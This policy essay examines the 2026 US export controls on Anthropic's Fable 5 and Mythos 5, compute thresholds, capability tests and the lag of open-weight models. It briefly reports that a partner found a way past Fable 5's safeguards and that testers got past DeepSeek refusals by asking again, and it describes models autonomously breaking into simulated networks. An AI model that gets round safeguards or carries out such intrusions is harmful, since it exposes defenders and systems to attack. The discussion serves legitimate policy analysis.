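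Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order, which required a licence before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". American export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, but the order covered other foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that these included some of its employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

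Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, Section 1758, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, in the export rules on military intelligence, lets BIS send a company an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

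This procedure was fast because it skipped public comment and most other checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences.

Earlier letters of this kind had usually barred a company from selling to particular customers without a licence. Just Security called this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

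### Two accounts of the danger

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or another country of concern could use the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave a fuller explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. He said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

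Anthropic said the letter had given no details of the government's concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company reviewed what it believed to be the report behind the order and concluded that the method revealed a few simple software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported further tests in which weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

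If Anthropic is right, foreign intelligence services could have got everything the order denied them from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials may have been more worried about what a determined attacker could obtain next, because Anthropic itself had described the abilities behind the safeguards as exceptional. Anthropic replied that, after thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

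Kessler told Congress that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". He said the assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at the same centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, but outsiders have only the company's account of it.

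Politics could also explain the order. The Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end.

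But OpenAI also came under pressure. On 26 June it said it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, so officials were probably concerned about powerful models in general, even if the quarrel with Anthropic made them quicker to act against that company.

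### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. Rozenshtein had pointed out that excluding them could prevent some of the researchers best placed to fix the safeguards from doing so.

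Fable 5, the public model, stayed off for several more days. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the government could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report serious failures of those safeguards quickly and to share its intelligence on misuse before publishing it. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research and work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

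These commitments were not conditions of a licence, and Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much the order added. But Anthropic was negotiating while its two newest models were switched off, which gave officials a great deal of leverage.

When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

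### A secret threshold

Kessler was referring to companies that did not follow a voluntary process created ten days before the letter. President Trump signed the order creating it on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the order sets no compute threshold.

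A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Hospitals, banks and utilities might then have time to repair flaws in their systems before attackers could use the same model to find them.

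The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed such licensing by order without some basis in a law passed by Congress. Formally, then, designation requires no more of a developer than the CET list does.

The CET list is public, but the voluntary framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Officials had finished the framework in early August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that they had no plans to publish it.

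People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines covered models as closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either term. "National security risks" sounds broader than the hacking ability that the president told agencies to measure. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release.

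Officials have reasonable grounds for some secrecy. A published test would show attackers which abilities worry officials most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to stay below the published limits. But a small company that took no part in the discussions can't tell whether its next model will qualify. Supercomputer makers made the same complaint in the 1980s, when exports depended on an unpublished list of machines.

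The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". This somewhat overstates the framework's legal force, because a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule, but it may still fairly describe the choice a developer faces after June 2026. Even OpenAI, which cooperated, said it did not think this kind of government access process should become permanent.

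### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government's power to issue another letter depends on what the order controls, which the June order left open. Rozenshtein writes that such an order might control a model's weights, its answers, or any use of the model.

Export control law fits model weights best, since they are a file that someone could copy and take abroad. But Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers when customers used the model, so an order limited to the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and almost nobody else.

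Some answers might also count as exports. The rules define technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so if a model explained to someone in Russia how to build a listed hacking tool, the explanation could be controlled technology. This theory would not cover a translated poem or a recipe. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not identify any item that the models would help someone make. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

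To justify the whole order, the department therefore had to treat access as an export. Its past positions make that difficult. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. The three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions for approved data centres left customers free to use controlled models online.

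In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the letter argued that Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. The bill suggests that BIS lacked this power but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about existing law, and the House is only one chamber of Congress.

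The government's best argument may be that diversion would make a ban limited to Russian and Chinese users easy to evade, since a customer in Canada can share a password with someone in Moscow in seconds. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing a risk. But the risk of diversion only explains why an order might need to cover every country, and doesn't show that typing a question into a model is an export. The argument also assumes that the safeguards would fail, which was the point in dispute.

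The law behind the Treasury's sanctions might have suited the order better, because those sanctions cover some services as well as goods and already stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the government from using that law to restrict "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what the order meant for other developers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the order a week later. The government could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide, as it had in Daniel Bernstein's case after relaxing its encryption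 rules.

BIS avoided the question when it restricted rented chips that November, because its rule covered sending chips to data centres abroad, which is plainly an export. Using a model that runs on a server in Virginia involves no such shipment. A lasting restriction on foreigners' use of American models would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress authorised it by law.

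Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least publish the technical features that concern it in a part of the control list meant for temporary entries. Developers would then know which models might be controlled, but BIS would still have to show that access to a hosted model counts as an export.

### Licences and free speech

A licence requirement might also conflict with the First Amendment. The argument starts from Bernstein's claim that people express ideas in source code. Developers who publish a model's weights also share knowledge, because other researchers can examine the model, test it and build on it. Requiring developers to get a licence before publishing would be the kind of prior restraint that Bernstein challenged.

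The usual reply is that nobody writes or reads weights the way programmers write and read code. A training program sets them, and most people who download them want to run the model. This makes weights more like object code, which the judges in Bernstein's case gave no opinion on. Researchers who study how models work internally do learn from weights, but they need special tools, and a court might decide that this is too small a share of all use to change the answer.

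The strength of a free-speech challenge probably depends more on what the licence restricts than on whether weights are speech in general. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer would have needed a licence to copy secret weights to certain foreign data centres. A company making such a copy isn't trying to communicate anything, so its free-speech claim would be weak. BIS did not restrict developers who wanted to publish their weights, and they had the strongest claim. A law that required a licence before anyone could release an open-weight model would be much easier to challenge.

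The June order raised a different problem, because users of a hosted model receive text. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. However, the ban on restricting such materials is in the sanctions law, whereas Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act. According to the Harvard Law Review, similar free-speech values underlie the export rules' exclusion for widely available software and Anthropic could plausibly have used that exclusion. But the public could use Fable 5 without being able to get a copy, which makes it hard to describe the model as published.

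A constitutional claim would not depend on which law the department used. Americans might argue that the order cut them off from a source of information. The government could reply that it had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic had decided to block everyone. That reply would be more convincing if the company had had a practical way to block only foreigners.

### China's draft catalogue

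On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. A developer could therefore sell customers in Brazil access to a restricted model running in Shanghai, but would need a licence to run that model in a data centre in São Paulo.

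Under the draft, a model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the top ten models in the world

The tests can give different results because many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose a model has 3 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

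6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would qualify on size. The model Z.AI was planning for November would also qualify on size, however much compute it took. A compute threshold alone might miss many of the models officials care about in a country whose developers are short of chips.

The top-ten test would not go out of date as the other two will, because its threshold rises as models improve. It resembles the old proposal to tie limits on supercomputers to a public ranking of the fastest machines. But developers could not be sure in advance where their models would rank. A model could need a licence in March and drop out of the top ten in April because another company had released a better one. Which models needed a licence would also depend on whose ranking officials used.

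| | AI Diffusion Rule | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Models that meet any of three tests |
| Are open models exempt? | Yes | Yes, if they are already public |
| Is online use restricted? | No | No |
| What happened next? | Officials never enforced it | Exporters must register while the ministry prepares a final list |

The draft is stricter on open models than the American rule was. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. A Chinese developer might therefore need permission before releasing the weights of a new model above one of the thresholds. That could matter a great deal outside China, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

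The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The controls could also help keep valuable technology at home, because a start-up moving to Singapore, as Manus did, might need a licence to take a covered model with it.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies exporting the listed technologies must register with the authorities in advance. Registration is less burdensome than a licence, but it shows officials which companies plan to send their models abroad, and where.

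## What a compute threshold or a capability test would catch

A model can meet the size test in China's draft catalogue and still fall far short of the compute test. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion. The parameter count alone doesn't show whether Moonshot used 10²⁶ operations to train it.

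### How much compute a model takes

The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, a model performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter it uses. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each of those parameters should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

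A model's total size does not appear in this estimate, because an idle parameter adds no operations. Three hypothetical models with 2 trillion parameters, each trained on 30 trillion tokens, could therefore need very different amounts of compute:

| Parameters in use for each token | Training compute | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | About one-eleventh |
| 500 billion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Nine-tenths |
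| All 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 times |

All three models meet China's size test, but only the one that uses all its parameters at once meets the compute test. Large open-weight models tend to be more like the one in the top row. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time, according to the model listing linked in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). If Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, training would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

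A size test also misses improvements that come from training a model on more text, which raises compute but leaves the size unchanged. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in these models grew about 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and mid-2025. At that rate, the developer of the model that uses 50 billion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over two years without enlarging it. But it would need about 330 trillion tokens, and there may not be that much useful text.

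### How a compute threshold ages

Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1

An ability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2025 would then take 10²⁵ by early 2027 and 10²⁴ by spring 2029.

Tripling a year is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. A tenfold saving could therefore take from 17 months to almost four years, so officials couldn't simply write a schedule of threshold reductions into the rule.

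A compute threshold for models has to fall over time to keep catching the same ability, whereas the limits on computers only ever had to rise. Lowering the threshold also brings in more models that nobody is worried about. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

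Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would be easy to administer, but the threshold has the same defect as a limit on supercomputers tied to a ranking of the fastest machines. It would rise with the largest training runs, even if developers could by then reproduce an old and dangerous ability with much less compute.

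### Compute that the threshold leaves out

Distillation lets a developer benefit from training compute that someone else paid for. Suppose an American company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time. A competitor collects a trillion tokens of its answers and uses them to train a smaller model. Producing those answers takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction:

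2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ operations

Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, computation used to make artificial training data counts toward a model's training total. Even with this included, the competitor would add 4 × 10²³ operations to its total, a 500th of the computation the American company used for training.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million, no matter how few operations it used. Officials could apply such a rule to a company that admits to distillation, but it would be harder to apply to one that hides it, as the White House says Moonshot did.

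A threshold on training compute also does not count the compute used to run the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models produce up to 100 million tokens while attacking a simulated network, and recorded how much further they got as they used more. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the 9 × 10²⁴ used for training in the earlier example. A determined attacker could make many such runs without changing the compute figure that the threshold applies to.

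### What today's laws do with the number

Three laws use training compute to decide which developers have to take extra care.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework |
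| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident |

The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its test results or its number of users. The Commission could still designate the model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. California has no such procedure for individual models, but it told a state agency to review the definition every year from 2027.

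Mistakes under these laws do fairly little harm. If California's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer writes an unnecessary report. If the threshold misses a dangerous one, the state can change the definition later, and the developer may have taken precautions anyway. Mistakes in export control do much more harm. A developer wrongly required to get a licence can lose its foreign customers, and in June 2026 Anthropic lost its American ones as well. If the rule misses a dangerous model and the developer publishes the weights, officials can't get them back.

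The argument over compute thresholds has mostly concerned the less serious kind of mistake. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, an outsider can check the estimate, and models trained with more compute can generally do more. Because compute is expensive, the filter also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but they do not want compute alone to decide which precautions a developer must take.

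Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thought compute was too unreliable a measure even for this, because its link to risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other indicators of risk.

Both sides want officials to look at more than compute, so they disagree mainly about how much the filter can acceptably miss. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, strengthened Hooker's case by pointing out that companies were getting better results by using more compute to run their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research rather than regulating individual models. That would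 catch a rich developer's efficient model, but an export rule still has to identify the item that needs a licence.

Heim and Koessler have the better argument on duties of care, since a regulator needs a first filter and a compute threshold is easy to apply. Hooker's objection is hard to answer if the threshold is used for an export ban, because it misses efficient models, and Chinese developers who are short of chips have the strongest reason to build those.

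### How a capability test could trigger a listing

With a capability test, officials don't have to guess what a given amount of compute can produce, but they have more decisions to make. They must choose an ability, build a test for it, set a pass mark and decide how hard testers should try to draw the ability out. Someone then has to test each new model, and a licence requirement would apply to those that pass.

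OpenAI already uses a capability test on its own models. Under its safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was at this level.

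The choice between "has reached" and "can't rule out" would matter a lot in a legal rule. If tests were weak, requiring a licence only after testers had proved an ability would let dangerous models through, while requiring one until they had ruled it out would restrict harmless models. The second version is attractive because it would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but companies would still need a licence whenever testers couldn't settle the question.

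A developer knows its model best but has a great deal to lose from a bad result. A government tester has less reason to be lenient, although it needs the developer's cooperation to study a closed model with its safeguards off. Companies also hire outside firms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results of one such firm's tests on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
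|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly better than Sol, but whether either model needed a licence would depend on where officials set the pass mark. Both would need one if the pass mark were one success on a hard challenge, and neither would if it were success on an elite challenge. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for models, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

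### The British network tests

AISI's tests come closer to what a real attacker does. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and other hosts. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, which suggested that the advance wasn't limited to Anthropic.

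AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger defences, and the designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, at $429.

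This result depended heavily on the set-up, so it is a less clean trigger for a licence requirement than it looks. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. Nobody was watching the network, so the models did not have to avoid detection. But the network was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users to trick, which left fewer ways in. AISI described the result as a lower bound.

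Effort matters too. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even under identical conditions, a few failures don't prove that a model is safe. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten, the chance that it will fail 12 times in a row is:

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

A tester could easily clear that model, but an attacker who ran it 50 times would almost certainly break in at least once. At a few hundred dollars a run, the attacker might think that worth the money.

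Officials would also have to decide whether to test with safeguards on. AISI switched them off, so its result describes the model and not the service the public can buy. OpenAI reported that, in tests that tried to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Testing without safeguards makes sense for a rule about exporting weights, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove them, but a rule about using a hosted model should take them into account, because they are part of what the customer gets. Much of the argument between Anthropic and the Commerce Department in June 2026 was about how well safeguards worked.

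Safeguards have little effect on tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks.

### How long a lead lasts

The test that Goodman and colleagues devised for supercomputers can be adapted to AI models. Officials can't keep a foreign government from using a model that anyone can download, so the best open-weight model sets the lower bound:

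ability of the best open-weight model < threshold ≤ ability that makes a model dangerous

Some thresholds would already fail, including any set at the level of the simple software flaws behind the June order. A threshold at the level of Zero Energy probably passes for now. How long it keeps passing depends on when an open-weight model can do the same.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day each day since then because no better open-weight model had come out. The next release could cut it sharply.

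Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that October.

| What the test measures | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight models |
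|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December | 93 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May | 4 months on average |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | July | 4 months |
| Attacks on whole networks (AISI) | July | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability overall (Barry) | October | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions were public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in the training data. Officials who relied on public scores might therefore drop a control too early. AISI's estimate of the lag could be too long, because its testers didn't try every method of improving the open-weight models' performance.

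CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was still well behind the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out. The gap had been wider before. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months.

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, one with abilities similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's will arrive in May or June 2027. It may arrive sooner, since GPT-6 Astra could already break into Zero Energy. AISI warns that the past lag doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

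American officials have rarely written a lasting rule in so little time. BIS took almost 13 months to stop Nvidia from selling the A800 in China, and a rule that took that long for GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive about half a year too late. This helps explain why Lutnick used a letter. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores internally before releasing anything, so officials might have more time if they learned about a model while it was still private. The voluntary testing process is meant to give them that early notice.

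### What a few months can buy

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", because defenders who can use the best closed models might find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable tools. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in its first month, the software company takes another month to write a fix, and a hospital takes three more to install it. The hospital has then fixed the flaw by the end of the fifth month, which is a month before attackers catch up if the lead is six months, but two months after if it is three.

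Defenders appear to be using the time. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, which runs most web servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

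Three weeks later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. The agency attributed much of the increase to widely available hacking software used with cheap open-weight models, or with closed models bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new, so more months of preparation would have helped only if organisations had used them to install existing fixes.

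Publishing a fix can help an attacker. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its developers work in public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive it and compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of the browser and built working attacks for about $1,000 each. A longer lead over open-weight models wouldn't close the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. Software companies would have to deliver updates faster or keep the details of a fix private until users had received it.

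In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made the fight over Anthropic's models pointless. That is right if the aim was to keep these abilities from hostile governments permanently. But a head start of a few months for defenders is worth having, and if that was the aim, the order was badly designed, because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders and used up 14 days of their head start.

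### Designing a list for a short lead

The earlier controls suggest four ways to improve a list of AI models: narrow entries, expiry dates, checks of foreign availability, and joint adoption by the countries that supply the technology. Some of these would suit AI much better than others.

A narrow entry tells a company whether it needs a licence. BIS's 2020 entry on software for satellite images did this, but its 2015 draft on intrusion software did not. Companies can more easily design products around a narrow numerical threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800. An entry for AI should therefore define the dangerous capability narrowly. It could cover the weights of closed models that can break into a defended network without human help, and leave out models that are just large. Officials would probably have to keep some of the test networks secret, for the same reasons as in the voluntary framework.

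The National Academies panel proposed expiry dates for CoCom's list, and these would also have helped with the computer limits. Goodman and colleagues recommended a yearly review for computers, but even that would come too late for AI models, where the lead is six or seven months. An entry that expired after six months would fit the evidence better.

A deadline forces officials to decide, but they can still decide badly, as GAO's complaints about the reports on computer limits showed. An expiry date would work better if renewal depended on a specific finding, such as a test showing that no open-weight model yet had the same capability.

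AI's clearest advantage over older technologies is that foreign availability is easier to check. The 1990s count of foreign encryption products relied largely on brochures, but an agency can download an open-weight model and run the same test it used on the American one. The test is also cheap. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

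The AI Diffusion Rule included such a check in its definition, which would have been worth keeping. The check is less reliable for foreign closed models, because testers who must use a company's online service can't switch off its safeguards.

Joint adoption would be the hardest to achieve. As with CoCom, it works best when few countries outside the group can supply the item. But the best open-weight models come from China, and Raschka puts the best American one about three months behind. Even if every US ally copied a US control on closed models, Moonshot could still publish its next model for anyone to download. Only the Chinese government could stop Moonshot, and the draft catalogue might give the government that power. But it has its own aims, and a licensing system that protects Chinese companies' technology would not necessarily block the models that most worry US officials.

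Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are a better target than weights because they are physical goods, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the best ones. Most of the governments that would have to agree on chip controls are also allies, and several already have matching rules.
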